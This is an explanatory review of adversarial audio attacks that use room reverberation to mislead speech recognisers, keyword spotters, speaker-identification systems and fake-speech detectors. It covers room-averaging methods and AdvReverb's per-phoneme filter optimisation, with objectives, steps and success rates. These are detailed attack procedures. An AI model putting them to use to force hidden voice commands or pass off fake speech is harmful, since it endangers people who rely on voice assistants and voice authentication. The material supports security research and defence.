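# Reverberation as an adversarial attack on machine-learning classifiers

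## Reverberation, adversarial examples and how attacks are measured

Reverberation is the pattern of reflections that a room adds to a sound. When someone speaks indoors, part of the sound travels straight to a listener or microphone, and the rest arrives slightly later, after bouncing off walls, furniture and people. Listeners in an ordinary room hardly notice the reflections and follow the words easily. Machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort sounds into categories such as "the word stop" or "synthetic speech", make more errors on reverberant speech. An attacker who chooses or designs the reflections in a recording may get a classifier to return the wrong word or accept the wrong voice, while a person who hears the same recording notices only that somebody was talking in a room.

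### How sound reaches a microphone

A room impulse response (RIR) is what a microphone picks up at one point in a room when a perfect click sounds at another. It predicts how the room would alter any other sound travelling from the same source position to the same microphone position. *Statistics of natural reverberation enable perceptual separation of sound and space* (Traer and McDermott, 2016) plots an RIR from a restaurant. It begins with a tall spike, which is the direct sound, arriving by the shortest path. A few separate spikes follow. These are the early reflections, most of which have bounced once or twice. Soon the echoes arrive so densely that they overlap, and this late reverberation, or tail, fades as surfaces and air absorb its energy.

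*Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020) places the start of the tail at about 50 milliseconds. The boundary matters because early reflections make speech easier for both people and speech recognisers to understand, while the tail makes it harder.

The RIR of a single room can change from one moment to the next. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) point out in *IMPERIO* that it depends on the room's size, the positions of the source and microphone, the walls, the furniture and the people present. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues add that a change of temperature is enough to alter it. Nobody outside the room can predict the RIR exactly, which makes it harder for an attacker to design a sound to play there.

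Two numbers summarise most of what matters in a response. One is the reverberation time, written T60 or RT60, which is the time a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, or to a millionth of its energy, after its source stops. It is 0.3 to 0.7 seconds in a typical living room, according to Haeb-Umbach and colleagues, and about 0.78 seconds in a home whose response appears in *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017). Noise often masks the last part of the decay, so researchers extrapolate. In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami (2026) fits a straight line between the points where the energy has dropped by 5 and by 35 decibels and extends it to 60.

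The other number is the direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR), the energy of the direct sound divided by the energy of its reflections, in decibels:

DRR = 10 log₁₀ (direct energy / reflected energy)

It falls as the speaker moves away from the microphone, even though the room's T60 stays much the same, so speech that sounds clear up close can sound hollow from across the same room.

Published DRR values may not be comparable, because papers use different time windows to separate direct from reflected sound. Goswami counts only a 2.5-millisecond window around the first arrival as direct. *Room Impulse Responses Help Attackers to Evade Deep Fake Detection* (Luong, Truong and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.5 milliseconds on each side of it, and some other work counts everything in the first 50 milliseconds. Suppose a response has a direct spike of height 1 and a single echo of height 0.4 that arrives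 5 milliseconds later. Energy is proportional to the square of the height, so both narrow windows give a DRR of 10 log₁₀(1/0.16), or about 8 decibels. The 50-millisecond window counts the echo as direct sound, which leaves no reflected energy and makes the ratio infinite.

### Convolution in time and in frequency

Convolution is the operation that adds up delayed and scaled copies of a signal. Write x for the dry signal, the sound as it left its source, and r for the room impulse response. The microphone receives x * r, where the star stands for

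y[n] = Σₖ x[k] r[n − k]

For example, a dry signal might have two samples, (1, 0.5), and a room's response might be (1, 0, 0.4). This room passes the sound on unchanged and adds a copy at 40% strength two samples later.

| | Sample 0 | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| At the microphone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

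A real response, at 16,000 samples a second, runs to thousands of entries, but the procedure does not change.

In terms of frequency the operation looks simpler. Any sound is a sum of pure tones, and a room can do only two things to a steady tone: change its strength and shift its timing. Convolution in time therefore amounts to multiplication in frequency, Y(f) = X(f) R(f). For the direct spike with an echo of 0.4 after 5 milliseconds, the factor is

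|R(f)| = |1 + 0.4 e^(−2πi · f · 0.005)|

A 200 Hz tone completes exactly one cycle in 5 milliseconds, so the echo arrives in step with the direct sound and raises the amplitude to 1.4 times that of the direct sound alone, a boost of 2.9 decibels. A 100 Hz tone completes half a cycle in that time, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and reduces the amplitude to 0.6 times, a cut of 4.4 decibels. The pattern repeats at higher frequencies, with peaks every 200 Hz and dips halfway between them. A nearby wall can produce this echo, because the reflected path needs to be only 1.7 metres longer than the direct one.

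Many audio classifiers first cut the sound into short overlapping frames, about 20 milliseconds long in the recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues attacked, and compute the logarithm of the strength at each frequency. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a short echo, which multiplies the strength at each frequency, adds nearly the same profile to every frame, such as a rise of 2.9 decibels at 200 Hz and a drop of 4.4 at 300 Hz. Vowels and voices differ largely in the frequencies at which their energy peaks. A profile that raises some frequencies and lowers others therefore shifts the features a classifier uses to tell one word or speaker from another.

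This neat picture breaks down for long responses. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues give frame lengths of 25 to 128 milliseconds, far shorter than the decay of a living room, so the energy of one frame leaks into many later ones. In each frequency band the received frame is then approximately a sum over earlier frames,

Y(t, f) ≈ Σ_τ R(τ, f) X(t − τ, f)

with t and τ counting frames. The end of a vowel spills into the consonant after it and fills the brief silences between sounds. A designed response can make use of both effects, the colouring within a frame and the smearing across frames.

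### Four classifiers

Voice assistants chain several classifiers together, and *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes three of them. Keyword spotting runs on the device and detects a wake word such as "OK Google" by assigning the audio one label from a fixed list, or "unknown". Once the device is awake, speech recognition returns a sequence of words. In Kaldi, the toolkit that Schönherr and colleagues attacked, a neural network estimates the probability of each speech sound at each time step, and a search then finds the likeliest sentence. To force a chosen sentence, attackers have to control many time steps in a row. Accordingly, Chen and colleagues found that added-noise attacks needed the largest alterations against speech recognition and the smallest against keyword spotting.

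Speaker identification compares voices, regardless of the words spoken. A network converts each utterance into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system stores the average embedding of a user's enrolment recordings as that user's profile. A new utterance is accepted only if its embedding scores above a threshold against one of the stored profiles. An attacker impersonates a user by raising the score against that user's profile above the threshold.

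Fake-speech detection separates bona fide speech, which comes from a real person, from spoofed speech, which someone has synthesised, converted from another voice or replayed to deceive. Luong and colleagues study only synthesised and converted speech. A fake-speech detector, too, compares a score with a threshold, and the attacker usually wants it to accept a fake as real.

### Adding a signal or filtering it

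An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier err while people still perceive the content correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks that use such inputs as "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker changes only the input to a model that is already trained and running.

Most audio attacks take their form from research on images. They use an additive perturbation, x + d, where x is the recording and d is a separate signal added to it. An optimiser adjusts d step by step to move the classifier's output towards the attacker's target, under a limit meant to keep d unobtrusive. Chen and colleagues describe the usual limits. The L∞ limit caps the change to any single sample, |d[n]| ≤ ε. An L2 penalty penalises the overall size of d, measured as the square root of its summed squares. Psychoacoustic masking confines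 d to times and frequencies where louder parts of the recording stop people from hearing it.

A convolutional perturbation, x * r, filters the recording as a room does. The limits on the size of d suit it badly, because d can be large when the audible change is small. The filtered recording can always be written as x + d, with d = x * r − x. In the two-sample example, d is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.2). Its largest entry is 40% of the signal's peak, and the signal-to-noise ratio, the energy of x over the energy of d, is 10 log₁₀(1.25/0.2), about 8 decibels. Random noise at that level would be plainly audible as noise, whereas a single early echo mostly changes the tone of a voice. Delaying (1, 0.5) by one sample gives a difference with more energy than the signal itself, for a ratio of −0.8 decibels, although nobody could hear a delay of one sixteen-thousandth of a second.

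Chen and colleagues, whose attack optimises a reverberation, ran into this with real speech. Their altered recordings had signal-to-noise ratios below −4 decibels relative to the dry originals, and a ratio that low would normally mean that noise had drowned out the voice. Relative to the same recordings with ordinary reverberation, the ratios were 18.7 to 30.3 decibels. The researchers regard the second comparison as the fair one. It is a fair measure of how far the attack departs from natural reverberation, but it is less useful for judging how the attack sounds to a listener who has reason to expect a dry voice, such as somebody checking a studio recording.

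A sensible limit on x * r therefore keeps r close to the responses of real rooms without restricting how much the waveform changes. This fits poorly with NIST's definition, in which an adversarial example resembles the original, for instance by some distance measure. Luong and colleagues still count reverberant speech as a type of adversarial sample, because people perceive nearly the same content while the alteration is meant to change the classifier's output. For sound, perceived similarity seems a better test than distance, which only approximates what people notice. *Hearing Without Noticing*, a 2026 paper on attacks hidden in music, similarly argues that keeping additive perturbations small has not made attacks stealthy against black-box systems in the physical world.

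An attacker may feed a file straight into the system or play it over the air to a microphone. Playing it over the air adds the reverberation of a real room, with impulse response h. An additive attack x + d then arrives as (x + d) * h, and a convolutional attack x * r arrives as x * r * h, which combines the effects of two rooms. *ClearMask* (2025), a paper on protecting voices against deepfakes, notes that reverberation often ruins faint additive perturbations before they reach the microphone.

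### How people hear through a room

Keeping r close to real rooms limits the choice of r, because Traer and McDermott found that the reverberant tails of real places have much in common. They sent seven volunteers text messages at random times, 24 a day for two weeks, asking where they were, then measured impulse responses in 271 of those places, including lifts, forests, restaurants and street corners. Within about 50 milliseconds, the response came to resemble random noise under a smooth envelope. The energy in every frequency band decayed exponentially, most slowly between 200 and 2,000 Hz, and the differences between bands were larger in more reverberant places.

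Listeners rely on these regularities. They could not tell a real room's response from synthetic noise shaped to follow the regularities, but they easily detected responses that faded linearly or ran backwards. In another experiment, they heard three unfamiliar sounds in the same simulated room, each at a different distance, and had to say whether the first or the last came from a different source. All three waveforms differed, so comparing them directly helped little, but people still did well above chance. They did worse as the reverberation grew longer, and worse again when its decay broke the natural pattern, even though the researchers had equalised the amount of distortion. A simple model that compared the three sounds directly showed no such advantage for natural rooms. The most likely explanation, which Traer and McDermott give, is that listeners partly separate what they hear into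 a source and a room, using their expectations of how rooms behave. Brain recordings in *Hearing Scenes* are consistent with this, since responses to the size of the space were separable from responses to the sound in it.

When high frequencies outlasted low ones in these experiments, listeners often reported a sound in a room plus a separate hiss, so an attack optimised without regard to natural decay may produce the conspicuous noise it was meant to avoid. But as long as the decay follows the natural pattern, people seem insensitive to detail. They did not notice when the researchers removed the early reflections or replaced the fine structure of the tail with random noise. A classifier may well respond to such detail, which would let an attacker change it without listeners noticing. However, the experiments played identical sound to both ears, whereas differences between the ears provide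 extra cues in ordinary listening.

Human robustness also has limits. García-Lázaro and Teng (2024), in *Sensory and Perceptual Decisional Processes Underlying the Perception of Reverberant Auditory Environments*, found that 20 listeners could tell real from synthetic reverberation with about 75% accuracy when asked to attend to the room and not the speech. The synthetic responses varied in realism, so this need not contradict the earlier finding, but it shows that people can judge a room when they have a reason to. People may also cope better with reverberation in speech than in some other sounds. Traer and McDermott (2018), in *Human recognition of environmental sounds is not always robust to reverberation*, tested everyday noises such as footsteps and hammering and found that the effect of reverberation depended on the conditions in which people usually hear each sound.

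### Success rates, error rates and what the attacker knows

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. In a targeted attack, only one chosen wrong output counts. If the attacker's target is the keyword "stop" and the classifier labels 95 of 100 altered recordings as "stop", the rate is 95%. An untargeted attack counts any wrong output, so its rate is easier to raise and includes mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. The keyword spotter that Chen and colleagues attacked is 95.3% accurate on clean speech. Ordinary errors would account for nearly half of a 10% untargeted success rate against it, unless the experimenter had first excluded the clean clips it gets wrong.

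The usual measure for detectors is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Suppose a fake-speech detector scores 100 real and 100 fake clips, with high scores meaning "real". At a threshold of 0.5 it rejects 2 real clips and accepts 14 fakes. At 0.7 it rejects 15 real clips and accepts 1 fake. At 0.6 it makes 6 errors of each kind, so its EER is 6%.

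Now an attacker adds reverberation to the fakes, and their scores rise. With the threshold still at 0.6, the detector lets 16 fakes through. The EER rises less, because it is measured at whichever threshold makes the two error rates equal. That threshold might now be 0.65, with both error rates at 10%. An operator who does not know of the attack will leave the threshold at 0.6, so a change in EER can understate the practical harm.

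The EER can also be measured for human listeners, but then the attacker wants it to be high, and 50% means the listeners are guessing. Chen and colleagues had 30 volunteers rate how likely each clip was to be a noisy attack. For additive perturbations under the L∞ and L2 constraints, the listeners' EER averaged 7% and 6%, so they caught nearly all of them. Masked perturbations were much harder to detect, with an EER of 28%. But a filter called Dompteur, which deletes the parts of a recording that people cannot hear, also deleted most of those perturbations. Adapting the attack to the filter made its noise audible again, and the EER fell back to 7%. That result is the main argument for perturbations that people may hear but will take for something natural.

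A success rate is hard to interpret without the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of a network but not its trained values. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and optimises against it, as in the Dompteur test. An attacker without access to the target can build the alteration on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. White-box results are useful mainly for showing the worst case.

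### Accident, choice and optimisation

Reverberation causes errors even without an attacker. Goswami ran 1,500 utterances through Whisper small, a speech recogniser, once clean and once with simulated room reverberation. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true transcript, rose from 5.20% to 7.70%. It was about 6% in rooms with a T60 of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. The worst cases combined a long T60 with a low DRR.

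Larger error rates usually come from tests that also add noise. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) tested current recognisers in simulated furnished rooms. Across the 15 leading systems, the mean word error rate rose from 4.4% for dry speech to 10.1% for reverberant speech with little noise and 41.3% with a lot. On a smaller set, Goswami found that white noise raised the rate for reverberant speech from 8.00% to 30.95%. Reverberation alone therefore makes a modern recogniser get only a few more words in a hundred wrong, at least at ordinary reverberation times, and chance determines which words those are.

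A chosen but unoptimised effect differs in purpose, though the physics may be identical. An attacker adds reverberation to mislead a classifier, but uses an off-the-shelf room response without tuning it to the classifier's output. Luong and colleagues did this with fake speech, using recorded and synthetic rooms chosen without reference to the detectors under test, and more of the fakes went undetected. The method requires no access to the model and hardly any skill, but it gives the attacker little control over which error the classifier makes.

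An optimised perturbation is reverberation shaped using feedback from the classifier. AdvReverb, for instance, starts from a real impulse response and adjusts it by following the classifier's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the impulse response would change the output. This lets an attacker target a chosen word or speaker, but it normally requires white-box access or a large number of queries.

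An attacker who uses the detector's responses to select a reverberation effect is optimising it, while one who selects it without them is only choosing. Trying 500 ready-made rooms on a detector and keeping the one that works best is therefore a crude form of optimisation, and that room's success rate will look higher than it would on new recordings. A chosen effect needs to be compared with ordinary rooms, because if a random living room causes the same error just as often, the attacker has gained nothing by choosing.

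## Early attacks that had to survive the room

Researchers studying audio attacks first treated reverberation as an obstacle. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker could add quiet noise to a recording and make DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, return any sentence the attacker chose. Their attack succeeded every time when they fed the file straight into the recogniser. It never succeeded when the recording was played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, according to *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018), which aimed to fix this. CommanderSong, another 2018 attack, did work over the air against the speech recogniser Kaldi, but its noise had more than 60% of the energy of the songs it was added to.

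Recognisers work fairly well on the reverberant speech x * h. The noise d is more fragile, because the optimiser fitted it to the model's response to one exact waveform, and the room changes that waveform to d * h. Even moving the microphone slightly can change what it records. An echo that arrives 5 milliseconds after the direct sound, at 40% of its strength, multiplies the amplitude of a 1,000 Hz tone by 1.4. Lengthening the reflected path by 17 centimetres delays the echo by another half a millisecond and reduces the factor to 0.6.

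### Averaging over rooms

The remedy came from research on images. Athalye and colleagues had optimised the surface of a 3D-printed turtle over many viewpoints at once, so that a classifier took it for a rifle from almost every angle. The audio version replaces viewpoints with room impulse responses:

1. Collect or simulate many responses, h₁ to h_K, from different rooms and positions.
2. Convolve the altered recording x + d with each of them.
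3. Run every result through the classifier f and compute the loss L, a number that is small when the output is close to the attacker's target t.
4. Average the losses, change d slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeat, often thousands of times.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the d that minimises

(1/K) Σₖ L(f((x + d) * hₖ), t) + α‖d‖

where α sets the penalty for loud noise. Noise that depends on a strong 1,000 Hz component will do well with some responses and badly with others, so the average steers the optimiser towards changes that work with most of them.

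Step 4 requires the gradient of the loss with respect to d, and convolution makes this easy to compute. Sample m of the played sound contributes to sample n at the microphone with weight h[n − m], so that weight is the derivative of sample n with respect to sample m. For their Imperio attack, Schönherr and colleagues placed the convolution in front of Kaldi's network as an extra layer. They removed the layer for the real attack, when an actual room convolved the sound.

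Attackers can save computation by sampling rooms instead of averaging over all of them at every step. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) drew one random room at each step in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, and Imperio draws a new one every ten steps. Over many steps, the sampled rooms approximate the full average.

### Simulating a box-shaped room

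Measuring hundreds of rooms is laborious, so most of these attacks simulate them with the image-source method, which Allen and Berkley published in 1979. The method treats each wall as a mirror, so sound that bounces off a wall seems to come from an image of the source, as far behind the wall as the real source is in front. Mirroring these images in the other walls accounts for sound that bounces more than once. In a box-shaped room the images form a regular pattern, so a computer can list them quickly.

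Each image contributes one delayed and weakened click. Apart from a constant factor, the response is

h(t) = Σᵢ (β^nᵢ / ℓᵢ) δ(t − ℓᵢ/c)

Here ℓᵢ is the distance from image i to the microphone, nᵢ the number of bounces, β the share of the amplitude that a wall reflects, c the speed of sound and δ a click.

Schönherr and colleagues tested Imperio in a laboratory where the loudspeaker and microphone stood 2.97 metres apart, both 1.2 metres above the floor. The direct sound takes 8.7 milliseconds to reach the microphone. The floor reflection travels 3.82 metres, as if it came from a mirror image of the loudspeaker 1.2 metres below the floor, and arrives after 11.1 milliseconds. If the floor reflects 90% of the amplitude, the echo reaches the microphone with 0.9 × 2.97/3.82, or 70%, of the direct sound's amplitude.

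Imperio's simulator takes ten numbers: three for the size of the room, three each for the positions of the source and microphone, and the T60, which determines how much the walls absorb. Schönherr and colleagues drew all ten at random, with walls 2 to 15 metres long, ceilings 2 to 5 metres high and a T60 of up to one second. The simulated rooms are rectangular and contain no furniture or people.

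### The first results

Yakura and Sakuma used 615 measured impulse responses. They restricted the adversarial noise to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well, and added random hiss during optimisation. They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song, then played them half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room. DeepSpeech returned the target phrase on all ten plays of each of the six combinations of phrase and clip, and again when they broadcast the clips by FM radio.

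The 100% rate is less impressive because the researchers selected for it. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that had always succeeded. An attacker repeating the procedure would need long access to the room. Their comparison with and without impulse responses is more informative. For "hello world" in the Bach clip, the signal-to-noise ratio was 9.3 decibels with them and −4.2 without, so leaving them out meant using about 22 times as much noise energy.

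Qin and colleagues tried to make Lingvo, a more modern recogniser, transcribe whole sentences of their choosing. They optimised the noise over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested it in 100 others drawn from the same distribution. Noise optimised without simulated rooms never produced the target sentence in the test rooms. Noise optimised with them succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, or about 50% when the researchers also shaped it to hide under the speech. Lingvo transcribed only 31% of unaltered sentences perfectly in the same test rooms, so it transcribed the attackers' sentences more reliably than ordinary speech. However, listeners reported noise in 83% of their judgements of the hidden version, against 6% for clean audio, and the researchers acknowledged that the attack did not yet fully work in a real room.

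Imperio worked in real rooms, but not often. Schönherr and colleagues made 20 altered speech recordings for each condition and played each one five times, leaving out any that were too loud to play without distortion. They measured the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. With a T60 of 0.42 seconds, the rate was 42.2%, and five of the 20 recordings produced the sentence perfectly. With a T60 of 0.65 seconds, the rate was 91.6%, and no recording produced the sentence perfectly.

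These recordings were made using only the first 512 samples of each response, about 32 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second. Using 8,192 samples reduced the rate at 0.65 seconds to 68.7%, with two perfect results, but required more noise. The researchers argue that one success is enough, since an attacker can prepare many recordings and play the best one.

Reverberation time did not predict success from one room to another. A lecture room with a T60 of 0.80 seconds gave a word error rate of 40.0%, while an office at 0.64 seconds gave 74.0%. The loudspeaker was 2.9 metres from the microphone in the lecture room and 3.7 metres in the office, which may partly explain the difference. One of the 20 recordings worked from outside the office, through an open door.

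Attacks on speaker recognition used the same method. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, optimised a one-second noise that an attacker can loop under any speech to make the system mistake the speaker for someone else. In a simulated room, the attack succeeded 1.33% of the time when the noise was optimised without impulse responses and 90.19% when it was optimised with them. Li and colleagues (2020) reported that a similar attack succeeded 98% of the time with files and 50% over the air.

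### One room or many

All these attackers assumed they should sample varied responses, but responses can vary because the room differs or because the loudspeaker and microphone have moved. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried to separate the two. They optimised noise for the phrase "Please open the door" using a fixed pool of 32 or 128 simulated responses, either all from one room with only the positions changing or each from a different room. They also ran the attack with new responses at every step. The table gives the share of correct target transcriptions in simulated tests.

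| Responses used in optimisation | One room | Many rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| 128 | 47.8% | 45.7% |
| New ones at every step | not tested | 86.2% |

The number of responses mattered a great deal, but the variety of rooms hardly mattered. Ettenhofer and colleagues infer that the relative positions of loudspeaker and microphone may influence the outcome substantially more than the room does. This is physically plausible, since moving either device changes the length of every reflected path and so shifts the peaks and dips in the frequency response. Xie and colleagues' result is compatible with this inference. They used 100 pairs of positions in one simulated room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres, and the noise worked at 20 new pairs, but they did not test it in a second room.

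This inference is tentative because, with a small pool, the optimiser may fit the noise to the particular responses it has, wherever they come from. The table lacks a test that uses new positions in one room at every step. That test would show whether variety of rooms matters once the pool is no longer the limit. Real playback did not help settle the question, because none of these versions produced the target phrase over the air.

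Even the best version worked much worse in a real room than in simulation. Its word error rate for this phrase was about 11% in simulation and about 95% in an office with the microphone half a metre away. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation did not capture how loudspeakers and microphones colour the sound. Yakura and Sakuma's results support this, since none of their attacks worked without the frequency limit.

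### Does it help to know the room?

Schönherr and colleagues also compared their generic rooms with rooms resembling the laboratory, which measured about 8 by 7 by 2.8 metres. For the latter, they narrowed the range of dimensions, limited the T60 to between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, and used a response measured on site to decide when to stop optimising. The tailored attack did worse, with the word error rate for speech recordings rising from 42.2% to 65.0%. The researchers concluded that an attacker is better off without knowledge of the room.

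Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite in their office. Sampling T60 values from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds gave a word error rate of 95.0%. Narrowing the range to 0.4 to 0.5 seconds gave 74.8% and produced the only perfect transcriptions, on 8.4% of plays. They caution that the two experiments differ in recogniser, data, equipment and room.

Both results have weaknesses that soften the contradiction. Imperio's "matched" rooms had ceilings 3 to 5 metres high, a range that excluded the real ceiling's height. The generic attack also had no advantage in complete successes, since each version produced six perfect recordings out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong. Ettenhofer and colleagues never measured the office's T60. They tried five ranges there and inferred the T60 from the one that worked best, which amounts to tuning the attack on the target room. Perhaps matching the room helps the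 attack only if the match is accurate, and otherwise hurts it. An experiment that measured the T60 first, then varied it separately from the room's size, could settle this.

### Over-the-air success since 2025

Room simulation still makes a large difference against newer recognisers. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised an attack over more than 700 simulated rooms, with a box standing in for a sofa and a cloth-covered wall for a curtain. The attack produced the exact target in four of ten plays from a portable speaker to a laptop. Without room simulation, it never produced the exact target, and the phoneme error rate (the share of speech sounds that were wrong) rose from 3% to 91%. Leaving out the simulated loudspeaker and microphone halved the success rate.

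Protopopov's attack unexpectedly succeeded more often with a penalty on audible noise, 40% of the time instead of 0%. The penalised version was also optimised for 11.5 hours instead of one, which may explain the gain. People still heard it as noise. The success rates are rough because each condition used one recording, played ten times.

Making a speech recogniser produce errors seems easier than making it produce a chosen transcript. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers altered the acoustic features of speech and rebuilt the sound from them. When they played attacked and clean speech indoors to smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23% for the attacked speech and 7.45% for the clean speech. The low error rate for clean speech shows that the room and equipment were not the main cause of the errors, but the test covered only one indoor set-up.

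In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) generated a new sound of the same kind, such as a different gunshot, that a model mistakes for something else, rather than making small additions to the original. They prepared the sounds without information about the place or the equipment, played them outdoors amid heavy noise and re-recorded them with an iPhone. The attack reached its chosen target 18% to 19% of the time against Audio Flamingo 2, a model that answers questions about sounds. This suggests that an attack can be robust without simulating rooms, although an outdoor test gives little evidence about strong indoor reverberation.

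*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that most published attacks have never been tested in a room, and that methods which account for impulse responses often lose effectiveness in realistic conditions. Even tests described as "over the air" can be mild. The recordings for *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) were made in a soundproof studio, with the microphone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker. This is a sensible way to isolate the effects of the equipment, but success there would not show that an attack works across a living room.

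The same optimisation can also protect the speaker. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes AudioShield, which alters a person's speech so that recognisers cannot transcribe a private conversation. The method averages the loss over 615 measured responses, some from the survey by Traer and McDermott.

### From compensating for the room to using it

In all the room-averaging attacks, the attacker designs the perturbation d but cannot control the room's reverberation h. Making d robust usually makes it louder, which is why the listeners in Qin and colleagues' study noticed it so often. *ClearMask* traces the shift from Imperio, which compensates for reverberation, to AdvReverb, which uses reverberation as the perturbation. A designed reverberation played over the air still has to work in unknown rooms.

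## How AdvReverb and Echo optimise reverberation to mislead speech systems

Listeners tolerate a lot of reverberation, so an attacker who uses it as the perturbation does not have to keep it quiet. AdvReverb, which Chen and colleagues published in December 2023, relies on this tolerance. The attacker starts with a recording of speech or music, chooses a wrong output for the speech system to produce, and adjusts the recording's reverberation until the system produces it. The basic version assumes white-box access. AdvReverb does not modify the model, unlike TrojanRoom, a related attack in which reverberation triggers a backdoor in the model.

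The same group had first used the technique to protect privacy. *Privacy-Utility Balanced Voice De-Identification Using Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to send voice messages without revealing the speaker's identity to speaker-identification software. One additive method hid the speaker in 97.5% of recordings but left obvious artefacts. Each person's altered recordings also remained similar to one another, so an eavesdropper might still link them. The group therefore used filters shaped like room impulse responses and steered each recording towards a different target voice, which could be invented. This hid the speaker from research systems 98% of the time and from commercial systems 79% of the time. Hiding an identity is easier than the targeted attacks that followed, because any misidentification counts as a success.

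### One filter for each phoneme

A single filter for the whole recording gives an attacker little control, because it colours every sound in the same way, while turning one sentence into another requires different changes at different moments. AdvReverb therefore uses a separate filter for each phoneme, or speech sound:

1. Align the recording with its transcript, using software that finds where each phoneme begins and ends. In one example, the g of "golden" runs from 0.25 to 0.41 seconds. Merge phonemes that are shorter than the filter, and cut wordless music into equal pieces.
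2. Take a measured room impulse response r, keep only its beginning, where most of the energy lies, and copy it to every segment as a starting filter.
3. Convolve each segment xₖ with its own filter r′ₖ.
4. Join the results. Neighbouring segments overlap slightly, and one fades out as the next fades in, which prevents clicks.
5. Run the joined recording x′ through the speech system, change all the filters slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeat.

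The filters are short. The paper gives their length as 0.1 seconds when describing the method and 0.2 seconds when describing the experiments.

The objective combines the attacker's goal with two penalties:

L(F(x′), y) + α [ (1/K) Σₖ ‖r − r′ₖ‖ + ‖x * r − x′‖ ]

Here F is the speech system, y is the attacker's target and K is the number of segments. The first term is the adversarial loss, which is small when the output is close to the target. For keyword spotting, it falls as the probability of the target word rises. For speaker identification, it falls as the recording's embedding approaches that of the target speaker. For speech recognition, it falls as the probability of the target sentence rises, summed over all the ways of aligning that sentence with the recording.

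The terms in brackets keep the result natural. One penalises differences between each filter and the measured response, and the other penalises differences between the whole recording and x * r, the same speech with ordinary reverberation. The weight α determines how much naturalness counts.

In the earlier example, the signal is (1, 0.5) and the room response is (1, 0, 0.4). If the optimiser weakens the echo from 0.4 to 0.3, the filter changes by (0, 0, 0.1) and the recording changes by (0, 0, 0.1, 0.05). The penalties for these changes are 0.1 and about 0.11, so weakening the echo lowers the objective only if it reduces the adversarial loss by more than 0.21α. Neither penalty measures the recording's difference from the dry original, so the attacker can add all the reverberation in r without being penalised.

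### Success on three tasks

Chen and colleagues attacked three models, using recordings from outside the models' training sets.

| | Keyword spotting | Speaker identification | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BC-ResNet | ECAPA-TDNN | Wav2Vec2 |
| Source of speech | Google Speech Commands | VoxCeleb1 | LibriSpeech |
| Recordings | 1,750 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Optimisation steps | 200 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
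| Targeted success | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio against reverberant speech | 30.3 dB | 29.1 dB | 18.7 dB |

Speech recognition required the most steps and, as with added noise, the largest alterations. The choice of target mattered little. In a separate test with five target words, five target speakers and five target commands, success was close to 100% for each.

The success rates partly reflect how the researchers chose α. They looked for the value that gave a success rate of about 95% with the least damage to the sound, and tuned the additive attacks the same way. The comparison between methods therefore depends on sound quality at similar success rates.

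### Which comparison is fair

The signal-to-noise ratios in the table compare ordinary reverberant speech, the signal, with the attack's departure from it, the noise. The departure has about a thousandth of the speech's energy at 30.3 decibels and about a seventy-fourth at 18.7 decibels. When the dry originals are used as the signal instead, the same recordings have ratios below −4 decibels. The gap is smaller in the two-sample example, where the ratio is 20.6 decibels against the reverberant version and 10.5 against the dry one.

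Chen and colleagues also compared speech with ordinary reverberation to the dry originals, and it scored about as badly as the attack. Nearly all the measured change therefore comes from adding any reverberation, so reverberant speech is a fairer reference than the dry originals.

The ratios are weaker evidence that AdvReverb changes speech less than additive attacks do. For a single filter,

x * r′ = x * r + x * (r′ − r)

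so the attack is the same as ordinary reverberation plus a small added signal. AdvReverb's ratio counts only the added signal as noise. The additive attacks, which scored 3.8 to 29.8 decibels, started from dry speech and had no such allowance. A closer comparison would start the additive attacks from reverberant speech too, but the paper does not include one.

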